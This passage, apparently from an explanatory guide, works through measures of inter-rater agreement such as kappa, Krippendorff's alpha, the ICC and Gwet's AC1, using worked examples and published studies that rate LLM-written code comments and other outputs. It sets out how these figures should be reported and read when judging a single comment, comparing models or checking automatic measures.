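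The figure is easy to understand, but some of the matches may be luck, especially if one score is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. Anna gives a 4 to 40% of the comments and Ben to 20%, so both would give a 4 to 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of them by chance. The same calculation gives 12% for a score of 3, 4% for a 2 and 2% for a 1, so chance agreement is 26% in total.

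kappa = (0.60 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 0.46

Kappa is negative if the raters match less often than they would by chance.

### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 3 as just as bad a mismatch as a 4 and a 1. That makes sense for unordered categories, such as types of error, but not for a scale. Weighted kappa gives each mismatch a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

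The penalty is the difference between the two scores with linear weights, and the square of that difference with quadratic weights. Anna and Ben differ by one point on four comments, so the average observed penalty is 0.4 either way.

The expected penalty is the chance of each combination of scores times its penalty, added up over all combinations. For example, Anna would give a 4 and Ben a 1 in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of cases, with a linear penalty of 3 or a quadratic penalty of 9. The expected penalty is 1.16 with linear penalties and 2.20 with quadratic ones.

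- Linear: 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.16 = 0.66
- Quadratic: 1 − 0.4 ÷ 2.20 = 0.82

So the same twenty scores give a kappa of 0.46, 0.66 or 0.82, depending on the weights.

Weighting can change published results about as much. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) compared an LLM judge's scores for 100 code review comments with scores that two of the researchers had agreed on. For the clarity scores, which ran from 1 to 10, kappa was 0.64 without weights and 0.97 with quadratic weights. The researchers reasonably conclude that most of the differences were small. Quadratic weights almost ignore a one-point difference, but such a difference could decide whether an LLM rewrote a comment, because the researchers used a score of 7 as the cut-off between good and poor comments.

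### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa works only for two raters who score all the same items. In practice panels are often larger and some raters don't finish, as happened in MITRE's study. Krippendorff's alpha allows for any number of raters and for missing scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

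For numerical scales, researchers usually measure the distance between two scores as the squared difference. Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between scores for the same comment, which is 0.4 for Anna and Ben. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between all pairs of scores in the pool, whichever comments they belong to. Anna and Ben's twenty scores form 190 pairs, and the squared differences add up to 424.

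alpha = 1 − 0.4 ÷ (424 ÷ 190) = 0.82

Now suppose a third rater, Carla, scores only three comments, giving a 4 to comment 3, a 3 to comment 7 and a 1 to comment 10. To find the observed disagreement, we average the squared differences between each of the 23 scores and the other scores for the same comment, then average the 23 results. This gives 0.35. The expected disagreement is 2.36, so alpha is 0.85. The calculation includes Carla's three scores without discarding the seven comments she didn't score.

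If the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, alpha for Anna and Ben falls to 0.48. This is close but not equal to their Cohen's kappa of 0.46, because alpha pools the raters' scores when estimating chance agreement, while kappa keeps each rater's scores separate. The two measures are therefore not mathematically equivalent in this case, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, describes them that way.

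### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is based on three sources of variance in the scores: differences in quality between comments, differences in severity between raters, and a residual that covers everything else, such as one rater's slip or unusual opinion about a particular comment.

The standard way to separate these sources is analysis of variance. For Anna and Ben, the squared distances of all twenty scores from the overall average of 2.8 add up to 21.2. Differences between the comments' averages account for 19.2 of that, differences between the two raters' averages for 0.8, and the residual for 1.2. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom (9, 1 and 9) gives mean squares of 2.133, 0.800 and 0.133. The variances follow from these:

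- Comments: (2.133 − 0.133) ÷ 2 raters = 1.00
- Raters: (0.800 − 0.133) ÷ 10 comments = 0.07
- Residual: 0.13

Researchers then have to decide whether rater severity counts as error. If it does, the ICC measures absolute agreement:

ICC(2,1) = comments ÷ (comments + raters + residual) = 1.00 ÷ 1.20 = 0.83

If it doesn't, the ICC measures consistency, and the rater variance drops out:

consistency ICC = comments ÷ (comments + residual) = 1.00 ÷ 1.13 = 0.88

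Absolute agreement is the right choice if the score itself matters, for instance if a team publishes only comments that score at least 3. It is also right if different raters score different comments, because a comment assigned to a stricter rater will score lower. Consistency is enough if the same people rate every comment and the study only compares the comments with one another.

The other decision is whether to report the reliability of one rater or of the panel's average. In an average of *k* raters, individual differences partly cancel out, so the error is divided by *k*:

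ICC(2,k) = comments ÷ (comments + (raters + residual) ÷ k) = 1.00 ÷ 1.10 = 0.91

MITRE's reliabilities are of this kind.

The notation comes from Shrout and Fleiss's classic guide, *Intraclass Correlations* (1979). The first number gives the design. In design 1, each item has a different set of raters. In design 2, the same raters score every item and represent a larger population of raters. In design 3, the same raters also score every item, but they are treated as fixed, meaning they are the only raters of interest. Shrout and Fleiss pair design 3 with consistency, but ten Hove and colleagues consider the two decisions separate and argue that researchers should rarely, if ever, regard raters as fixed. Documentation studies usually aim to draw conclusions about experts in general, which supports treating raters as a sample.

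Shrout and Fleiss illustrate the choice with four raters who scored six items. The raters ordered the items similarly, but one averaged 2.5 and another 7.67. The variance was about 2.6 for items, 5.2 for raters and 1.0 for the residual, which gives these results:

| | One rater | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The formula for design 1 gives only 0.17 for one rater. Two papers could therefore report "an ICC of 0.91" and "an ICC of 0.17" for these data, and both figures could be calculated correctly. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the single-rater forms side by side, because a consistency figure well above the agreement figure shows that the raters differ systematically.

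The average of several raters' scores can be much more reliable than a single rater's scores. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which the average of 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90. The reliability of a single observer, which the researchers didn't report, was below 0.30. The 0.90 was correct for the averages, but the researchers drew conclusions about individual observers. Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting both figures in such cases.

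### Labels such as "good" and "substantial"

Papers often describe a coefficient with a verbal label. For the ICC, many use the scale in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016), which rates reliability as poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above 0.9. For kappa, the usual labels come from Landis and Koch, who called 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect.

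These labels are conventions. Koo and Li write that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* describes a different scale that most authors in its field follow, on which an ICC of 0.62 is good and 0.75 is excellent. Koo and Li would call 0.62 moderate and put 0.75 on the border between moderate and good.

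Koo and Li also advise applying the labels to the 95% confidence interval rather than to the estimate. Anna and Ben's consistency ICC is 0.88, but with only ten comments the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.97, so their reliability could be anywhere from moderate to excellent.

### When errors are rare

Suppose two raters check 1,000 comments and each flags 20 as false. Both flag the same 10, and each flags 10 others that the other rater accepts. Both accept the remaining 970, so they agree on (10 + 970) ÷ 1,000 = 98% of the comments.

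Each rater flags 2% and accepts 98%, so chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08%.

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

Now suppose half of the comments are false. Each rater flags 500, and they have 490 in common. Agreement is still 98%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.96.

The raters may be equally accurate in both cases. Suppose each correctly judges 99% of the true comments and 99% of the false ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If 10 of the 1,000 comments are false, each rater will catch nearly all of them and wrongly flag about 10 true ones. That produces the first set of numbers almost exactly, and 500 false comments would produce the second. Kappa falls from 0.96 to 0.49 only because fewer comments are false.

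The 0.49 is still useful. Because so few comments are false, half of those each rater flags are false alarms, even though the rater is right 99% of the time. Anyone correcting the documentation needs to know this, but percent agreement obscures it because the 970 comments that nobody flagged dominate the figure.

Kappa can also be imprecise in a large sample if errors are rare. With 1,000 comments, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.49 runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, because the result depends mainly on the 30 comments that at least one rater flagged.

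### When quality varies little

The ICC similarly depends on how much the comments differ in quality. Suppose that rater severity and residual error together contribute a variance of 0.4 to one rater's scores. If the true quality of the comments has a variance of 1.2, the single-rater ICC is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75. If that variance is only 0.1, the ICC is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.20.

The raters' errors are the same size in both cases, typically about 0.6 points (the square root of 0.4). That is small compared with the gap between a very good comment and a very bad one, but larger than the gap between two good ones. An ICC of 0.20 correctly indicates that one rater's scores can't put such similar comments in order, but it isn't evidence that the raters are careless.

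A low ICC can mean that the comments were similar in quality or that the raters were inconsistent. MITRE's ICC of 0.22 for truth in assembly comments could have either cause, and only the separate variances would show which. This ambiguity may become more common as models improve, because when nearly all comments are true and complete, kappa and the ICC tend to fall even if the raters are as good as before.

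Researchers can raise the ICC by including some very bad comments, and Koo and Li recommend using at least 30 varied items and three raters. But the ICC then describes agreement on that mixture. If a study aims to choose between four good models, a high ICC from a sample full of deliberately bad comments doesn't show that raters agree well enough to tell those models apart.

### Two studies with high agreement and low coefficients

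Both effects are easy to find in published studies. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o summarized 31 phone calls in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with suspected heart attacks. Each summary had two raters, drawn from a group of seven resident physicians. They listened to the call and scored the summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy and freedom from hallucination.

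The two scores matched exactly in 153 of 248 cases (62%), but weighted kappa averaged only 0.19. Because the average score was 4.6 out of 5, many of the matches must have been pairs of 5s, which two generous raters would often produce by chance.

The 0.19 is also unreliable. The kappas ranged from −0.23 to 1, and each was based on at most 16 pairs of scores because no two raters shared more than two calls. Those scores cover eight qualities of one or two summaries, so kappa mostly reflects whether two doctors agreed on a summary's weak points and is a poor measure of whether they could tell a good summary from a bad one. Calculating one coefficient per quality across all 31 calls would have been more useful.

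Some of the disagreement came from one rater, who had scored all five of the summaries with notably worse agreement than the rest. This rater gave the lower average in four of them and wrote very thorough comments about missing information, timing errors and unsupported inferences. A low kappa can thus reflect one person's unusually careful reading, so it doesn't mean that the majority was right.

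*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows an even sharper contrast between consensus and Krippendorff's alpha. Three experts per paper answered questions about 24 research papers on a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. On the multiple-choice questions, they reached consensus in 310 of 336 cases (92%), but alpha was 0.34.

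Consensus here means that at least two of the three experts chose the same answer, which can easily happen by chance. If a question has two options, at least two experts must agree. With four equally popular options, experts answering at random would reach consensus 62.5% of the time, and more often if some options were more popular than others. An alpha of 0.34 is therefore compatible with 92% consensus.

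The researchers blame alpha instead, arguing that with only three raters per question, a single different answer had a large effect. That would be a serious problem if they calculated alpha separately for each question, but one answer can hardly change an alpha calculated over all 336 cases. They replaced it with their own measures, such as the share of pairs of experts who chose the same option, which does not correct for chance. They have a point about how serious the disagreements were, because experts reached directly contradictory conclusions in only four cases, and alpha for unordered categories counts a contradiction the same as a milder difference of interpretation.

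### The dispute over Gwet's and Randolph's coefficients

Some statisticians think the fault lies in how kappa defines chance. Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two categories, it is:

chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the average share of comments that the raters flag. In the rare-error case, this is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9%, compared with 96% for kappa. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, Gwet traced kappa's odd behaviour to its chance formula and designed a replacement that can't exceed 50%.

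Justus Randolph's coefficient uses a simpler chance term, one divided by the number of categories. For two raters, it equals S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954. The argument for this chance term is that nobody told the raters how many comments to flag, so the number they flagged shouldn't affect how much agreement is expected by chance.

The table compares the coefficients for the two cases above and adds a third, in which each rater flags 20 of the 1,000 comments at random. The last row is the chance that one rater flags a comment that the other has flagged.

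| | Rare errors | Half are false | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Randolph's coefficient | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on "false" | 50% | 98% | 2% |

The first two columns support Gwet and Randolph. The raters could be equally skilled in both, and kappa is the only measure that would indicate a difference in skill. Kappas from two studies are hard to compare if one study had many more false comments to find.

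The third column supports kappa, because AC1 is 0.96 even though neither rater has read anything. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that researchers cannot simply swap one for the other. Kappa is zero whenever the raters' decisions are unrelated, but AC1 may not be.

Another weakness of Randolph's coefficient is that it depends on how many categories the rubric offers, including any that nobody uses. Anna and Ben's 60% agreement gives 0.47 on a four-point scale. The same scores on a ten-point scale, with six points unused, would give 0.56.

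The choice matters in real data. Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, had five physicians score 20 hospital discharge summaries, written by doctors rather than LLMs, on 12 questions. They reported both alpha and AC2, Gwet's version for ordered scales:

| | Average score | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical content | 77.0% | 0.49 | 0.72 |
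| Structure and organization | 80.0% | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Language and clarity | 86.8% | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Overall | 79.1% | 0.45 | 0.76 |

AC2 and alpha rank the three areas in opposite orders. For language and clarity, AC2 is high because most scores were high and close together, but alpha is near zero because the small differences that remained had almost nothing to do with which text the physicians were reading. Both coefficients describe the scores accurately. Bentheim and colleagues warn that the high AC2 may reflect scores bunched near the top of the scale.

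Even the overall alpha of 0.45 may overstate the raters' ability to tell summaries apart. The researchers calculated it over every combination of summary and question, so if all the summaries covered diagnoses well and allergies badly, agreement on that difference would raise alpha. The most lenient physician gave an average score of 87.3% and the most severe 74.8%. This 12.5-point gap is two and a half times the standard deviation of the summaries' overall scores.

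For studies of documentation, kappa or alpha is usually the better guide, because the purpose of rating is to find false comments or to tell better ones from worse ones. AC1 describes how often raters give similar answers, but when errors are rare it adds little to percent agreement, as an AC1 of 0.98 beside 98% agreement shows. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, because its values aren't comparable with those of kappa.

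### Which figures to report together

Readers need a few figures to see how the raters scored, because no single coefficient is enough. The first is the spread of scores, ideally as a table of how often each combination of scores occurred. The table shows whether most scores were at the top of the scale and lets readers calculate any other coefficient themselves. Percent agreement and the share of scores within one point of each other belong next to it.

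The study should then report one chance-corrected coefficient or ICC, chosen before the researchers see the results, with its confidence interval. It should state the weights for a kappa and the form for an ICC. For an ICC, Koo and Li ask researchers to report the design, whether the figure is for one rater or an average, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and the software used. The study can also report the ICC's item, rater and residual variances in one line, which show whether a low figure comes from similar items, severe raters or erratic ones.

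For Anna and Ben, all of this fits in a short paragraph:

Two raters scored the same ten comments before discussing them. They gave six comments the same score and differed by one point on the other four. The variance was 1.00 for comments, 0.07 for raters and 0.13 for the residual. These variances give an absolute-agreement intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.83 for one rater and 0.91 for the average of two. The consistency ICC for one rater was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.97).

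If raters mark comments as true or false, the most useful figures are four counts: how many comments both raters marked false, how many each marked false alone, and how many neither did. In the rare-error case, these are 10, 10, 10 and 970. They show that the raters agreed on 98% of all comments, but on only half of the 20 that each marked false.

Readers also need to know who the raters were and how many items they rated in common. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement*, a standard list for medical research, includes specifying both the population of raters and the population of subjects. An agreement coefficient based on five mainframe veterans' ratings of one program's comments may not hold for other raters or other code.

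## What low agreement does to a study's conclusions

A reliability of 0.22, like that of MITRE's assembly panel for truth, damages conclusions about whether a particular comment is good more than conclusions about which of two models writes better comments. Experts may disagree about many single comments and still agree about the averages, which is enough to compare the models.

| Conclusion | What the experts must agree on | What to look at |
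|---|---|---|
| This comment is good | The score of each comment | Panel reliability |
| This automatic measure tracks quality | Which comments are better | Panel reliability, to correct the correlation |
| This model beats that one | Which model is better on average | How much the gap between the models varies from rater to rater |
| The documentation is good | The general level of the scores | How far apart the raters' averages are |

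### Judging a single comment

If a team wants to publish the LLM-written comments that its experts rate highly and rewrite the rest, it needs the panel's average score for each comment to be highly reliable. The number of raters this takes depends on how reliable a single rater is.

Let Q be the variance in true quality between comments, where "true quality" means the average score that a very large number of similar experts would give. Let E be the variance of one rater's error, including severity. The reliability of one rater is

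r₁ = Q ÷ (Q + E)

Averaging the scores of *k* raters divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of the panel is

rₖ = Q ÷ (Q + E ÷ k)

The first equation gives E ÷ Q = (1 − r₁) ÷ r₁. Substituting that in the second gives

rₖ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. Anna and Ben, the two made-up raters, have a single-rater reliability of 0.83, so the formula gives 2 × 0.83 ÷ 1.83 = 0.91, the same as the direct calculation.

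Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, report both figures for a real panel. Trained evaluators scored LLM interpretations of interview excerpts, with three evaluators for each. The reliability of one evaluator was between 0.49 and 0.55, depending on the criterion, and that of the average of three was between 0.74 and 0.78, as the formula predicts. The researchers therefore used only the averages. (Both figures are probably a little high. The researchers used the consistency form of the ICC, which ignores severity, although different trios scored different excerpts.)

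MITRE published only panel reliabilities, but we can turn the formula round to find the reliability of one rater:

r₁ = rₖ ÷ (k − (k − 1) × rₖ)

For truth, this gives 0.73 ÷ (4 − 3 × 0.73) = 0.40 on MUMPS and 0.22 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.22) = 0.05 on assembly. The number of raters needed for a target reliability R is

k = R × (1 − r₁) ÷ ((1 − R) × r₁)

The table uses a target of 0.75, where Koo and Li's "good" range starts. The bracketed values come from the ends of MITRE's 95% confidence intervals.

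| Quality | MUMPS: one rater | MUMPS: raters needed | Assembly: one rater | Assembly: raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.40 | 5 (3 to 8) | 0.05 | 54 (17 or more) |
| Readability | 0.32 | 7 (6 to 8) | 0.04 | 79 (34 or more) |
| Completeness | 0.67 | 2 (2) | 0.05 | 57 (17 or more) |
| Usefulness | 0.59 | 3 (2 to 3) | 0.03 | 110 (26 or more) |

The assembly figures have no upper limit because their intervals reach zero or below. If the experts have no common view of which comments are better, no panel is large enough. So 54 is not a realistic recruitment target, and that many people who can read mainframe assembly would be hard to find anyway. A sixth or seventh rater would have made little difference. The formula also assumes that the new raters resemble the old ones and use the same rubric. If a clearer rubric raised the reliability of one rater from 0.05 to 0.30, seven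 raters would be enough.

Reliability is easier to interpret as a chance of getting two comments in the right order. If true quality and error are both roughly normally distributed, the chance that the panel ranks two randomly chosen comments correctly is

0.5 + arcsin(√rₖ) ÷ π

A reliability of 0.90 gives 90%, and 0.75 gives 83%. Chance would give 50%. MITRE's MUMPS panel also gets 83% for truth, but its assembly panel gets 66%, and a single assembly rater gets 57%.

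Panel reliability is also the correlation we should expect between the scores of two separate panels of the same size. The scores of a second group of five assembly experts would therefore correlate with those of the first at only about 0.22. If a comment scored one point above average with the first group, our best guess is that it would score 0.22 points above average with the second. If a team published the top tenth of the assembly comments, most of those comments' lead over the average would be due to chance.

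### Testing an automatic measure

Diggs and colleagues found weak correlations between automatic measures and the experts' ratings. Errors in the ratings may partly explain this, and the size of their effect can be estimated.

A correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors in the ratings leave the covariance alone on average, because they have nothing to do with the measure, but they increase the standard deviation of the ratings. The same happens with errors in the measure. Spearman worked out the effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

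observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the ratings)

Embedding similarity gives practically the same number each time for the same two texts, so we can take its reliability as 1. Even a perfect measure could then correlate with the ratings no higher than the square root of the ratings' reliability. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses this limit to judge how well models predict people's ratings. For assembly comments, the limit is √0.22 = 0.47 for truth and 0.35 for usefulness.

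Dividing MITRE's correlations for embedding similarity by these limits gives an estimate of the true correlations:

| Quality | MUMPS: observed | MUMPS: corrected | Assembly: observed | Assembly: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Completeness | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Readability | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Usefulness | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

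Correcting for unreliable ratings raises the best correlation on MUMPS only from 0.34 to 0.37, which still accounts for just 14% of the variance in usefulness. Unreliable ratings therefore don't explain the poor results, and the finding that none of the tested measures works well is sound for MUMPS. The finding is much less certain for assembly, where a correlation of 0.31 could come from a poor measure or from a fairly good one compared with unreliable ratings.

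This doesn't establish that embedding similarity works on assembly. When reliability is close to zero, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the corrected correlation. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two scores for how hard images are for a model to learn, separately for 100 classes of image. Some of the reliabilities were near zero, and Spearman's correction gave impossible correlations, above 1 in magnitude, for 70 of the classes. The largest was about 24,000.

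The same could easily happen with MITRE's figures. A reliability of 0.09 is well inside the confidence interval for truth in assembly, and it would raise the correlation from 0.31 to 1.03. Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the correction to avoid overcorrecting. The assembly reliability is not significantly above zero at the usual 5% level and would be borderline at the 10% level they use. Using the upper end of MITRE's interval (0.48) would give a corrected correlation of 0.45. The true value could be higher or lower, because the 0.31 also has sampling error.

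All of this assumes that Diggs and colleagues correlated the measures with the panel's averages. They don't say whether they did, but we can check using the correlations they marked as significant. With *n* data points, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.96 ÷ √n. In the assembly results for these measures, 0.15 was significant and 0.13 was not, so *n* was between about 160 and 250, allowing for rounding. The experts gave the LLM comments on assembly about 1,800 individual ratings, enough to make even 0.05 significant. Diggs and colleagues therefore probably used averages, though for fewer than half of the 544 comments. If they had used individual ratings, we would also have to divide by the square root of 0.05, which would give a corrected correlation of 1.34, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

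However, the averages may have come from fewer than five raters. The assembly comments had 3.4 ratings each on average, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean of 3.4 ratings a reliability of only 0.16, which would make the corrected correlation for truth 0.77.

On MUMPS, the significance markers imply between about 900 and 1,300 data points. That is more than the 742 LLM comments but fewer than their roughly 2,500 ratings, so the check is inconclusive. Whether the study used individual ratings matters less for MUMPS, because even if it did, the 0.34 for usefulness would rise to 0.44, which is still modest.

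Two other studies show how to read a corrected correlation. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how safe streets look with people's ratings. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, but the correction raised the model's correlation only from 0.262 to 0.355, so noisy ratings were a small part of the reason the correlation was low. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a corrected correlation of 0.83 for an automatic score of spoken fluency, but warns against treating it as the human standard. A single trained rater correlated at about 0.62 with the average of 80 raters. Comparing the automatic score's corrected correlation with the rater's uncorrected one would unfairly favor the automatic score.

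### Comparing two models

Averages over many comments can be reliable even when the scores for single comments aren't. If an expert underrates one of a model's comments and overrates another, the errors partly cancel out.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had two researchers with chemistry expertise score 60 explanations that LLMs had written while planning experiments, six from each of ten models. The two experts' scores for how well each explanation predicted an experiment's results had a rank correlation of 0.65. Averaging each expert's six scores for a model raised the correlation to 0.94 across the ten models (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.00).

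Averaging doesn't always help this much. The same experts also scored how well each proposed experiment tested the difference the model had identified. The correlation between their scores was 0.73 across individual explanations and 0.60 when scores were averaged by model. With only ten models, the interval for the second figure runs from −0.26 to 0.91, which is too wide to tell whether averaging made agreement worse.

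Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found the same improvement with far more data. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. The researchers measured how well pairs of translators agreed on the ranking of the systems, using Kendall's tau:

| | Ranking on one document | Ranking on all shared documents |
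|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| English–Chinese | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The Chinese raters agreed less than the German raters about single documents but more about the systems overall. Agreement on single items therefore does not reliably predict agreement about systems.

Riley and colleagues also simulated repeated studies from their data to see how often a second study would confirm every significant difference found in the first. For English–German, having the same rater score all systems' translations of a document roughly doubled that chance, compared with assigning translations freely. A severe rater then marks down every system, so none is disadvantaged by being assigned to that rater more often. With a fixed budget, collecting one rating each for many documents also worked better than collecting two ratings each for half as many. Single ratings suit a study that ranks systems,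 but a team deciding which comments to publish needs several ratings of each comment.

Averaging over comments cannot remove an expert's general preference for one model. Suppose five experts compare models A and B. One likes A's brief comments and on average gives them half a point more than B's. Another prefers B's longer explanations. Having the experts rate more comments would measure these preferences more precisely, but it wouldn't make the five more representative of experts in general.

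For each expert, take the average score for A minus the average score for B. The standard error of the panel's overall difference is then

standard error = √(P ÷ k + N ÷ (k × n))

where P is the variance of preferences between experts, N is the variance of one expert's differences from comment to comment, *k* is the number of experts, and *n* is the number of places in the code where each expert compares the two models' comments. (To keep things simple, this assumes that the comment-to-comment differences are independent between experts.) If preferences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the differences between comments have one of 1 point, the results are:

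| Experts | Pairs of comments each | Total comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.12 |

With five experts, the standard error cannot fall below 0.5 ÷ √5 = 0.22, however many comments they rate. With so few experts, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or about 0.62 points, on either side of the estimate. That would be a large difference between two good models on a four-point scale. Spreading the same 500 comparisons over 20 experts instead of five nearly halves the standard error.

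In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found that their comparisons between models depended on the raters. Eight LLMs summarized the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences. When the researchers tested the average ratings in the usual way, with the sentences as the sample, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant at the 5% level, but none were significant with the raters as the sample. All three raters agreed on the better model in only five of the 28 pairs. Leaving out one rater put Claude 3 Haiku first, and leaving out another put it last.

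They calculated that with three raters, the reliability of the model averages would not reach 0.8 however many sentences were rated, but that 27 raters would be enough with the existing 290 sentences. Even 27 is probably too few, because the raters disagreed about the models more than the models' averages differed, so the data are compatible with no real difference between the models. Experts checking facts about code should agree more than people choosing emojis, which is largely a matter of taste, but judging whether a comment is useful also involves taste.

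Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the same algebra to LLM judges and reached the same limit. With a single judge, the reliability of the model averages can't exceed

variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance in the judges' preferences between models)

For questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, Anand estimated this limit at 0.60 with nine LLM judges and 0.80 after leaving out three, one of them deliberately weak. A reliability figure therefore depends on which judges it is meant to represent, whether they are LLMs or people. MITRE's mainframe veterans, for example, probably don't represent the younger programmers who will inherit the code.

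Riley and colleagues' advice to use one rater per document does not contradict these results. They spread the documents over six or seven translators and drew on the same translators in every simulated study. They showed that a study would usually give the same ranking if repeated with those translators, but not whether other translators would produce that ranking. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows how much the choice of raters can matter. In its simulations on one dataset, the ideal number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the model accounted for each rater's habits across items.

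Some studies don't need to generalize to other experts. If a company's five maintainers are the only people who will read the documentation, it is enough to know which model those five prefer, and having them rate more comments will help show this. A paper that recommends a model to other organizations needs to treat its raters as a sample of a larger group of experts.

MITRE's comparisons are hard to assess because the paper gives no averages by rater. On assembly, Llama 3's comments scored only about 0.2 or 0.3 points below the original ones for truth on the four-point scale, depending on how MITRE converted the scores. If the experts' preferences varied as much as in the example above, that gap could easily disappear with a different panel. The paper charts 95% confidence intervals for the averages but doesn't explain how MITRE calculated them. If MITRE treated every rating as independent,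 the intervals leave out the differences between experts' preferences. Each expert's average for each model would show whether all five rated Llama 3 lower.

Averages may also make automatic measures look better than they are. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that measures that correlate highly with people's average scores for summarization systems may separate only very good systems from very bad ones. Among systems that score close together, ROUGE-1, a word-overlap measure, has a near-zero correlation with people's scores. With few systems, even a high correlation may be due to chance. Han, Shin and colleagues had only five models, and a correlation of 0.60 between the LLM judge's combined scores and people's had a p-value of 0.28.

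### Claiming that quality is high

When a study concludes that documentation is good because comments averaged 3.4 out of 4, that conclusion depends on how severe the raters were. Severity cancels out when the same raters compare two models.

The three emoji raters show how much low agreement can weaken a study's conclusions. On a five-point scale, their average ratings for the same material were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. One rater could fairly call the emojis excellent and another could call them mediocre. The average of all three is 3.5, but the 95% confidence interval for the average among speakers in general runs from 1.6 to beyond the top of the scale. The 6,960 ratings barely narrow this interval because they come from only three people.

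A claim that the comments are good overall does not require high inter-rater reliability. If five experts each average between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 4, they agree that the comments are good, even if the ICC is near zero because they deduct their few points from different comments. However, all five could still be missing the same errors.

MITRE required an average rating above 7 out of 10, which is an absolute standard. A more lenient panel might have passed the assembly comments, and a stricter one might have failed some of the MUMPS comments. The comparison with the original comments is more reliable because the same experts rated both. It would be more reliable still if each expert had rated the same number of comments from every source.

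### Inconsistent raters or similar comments

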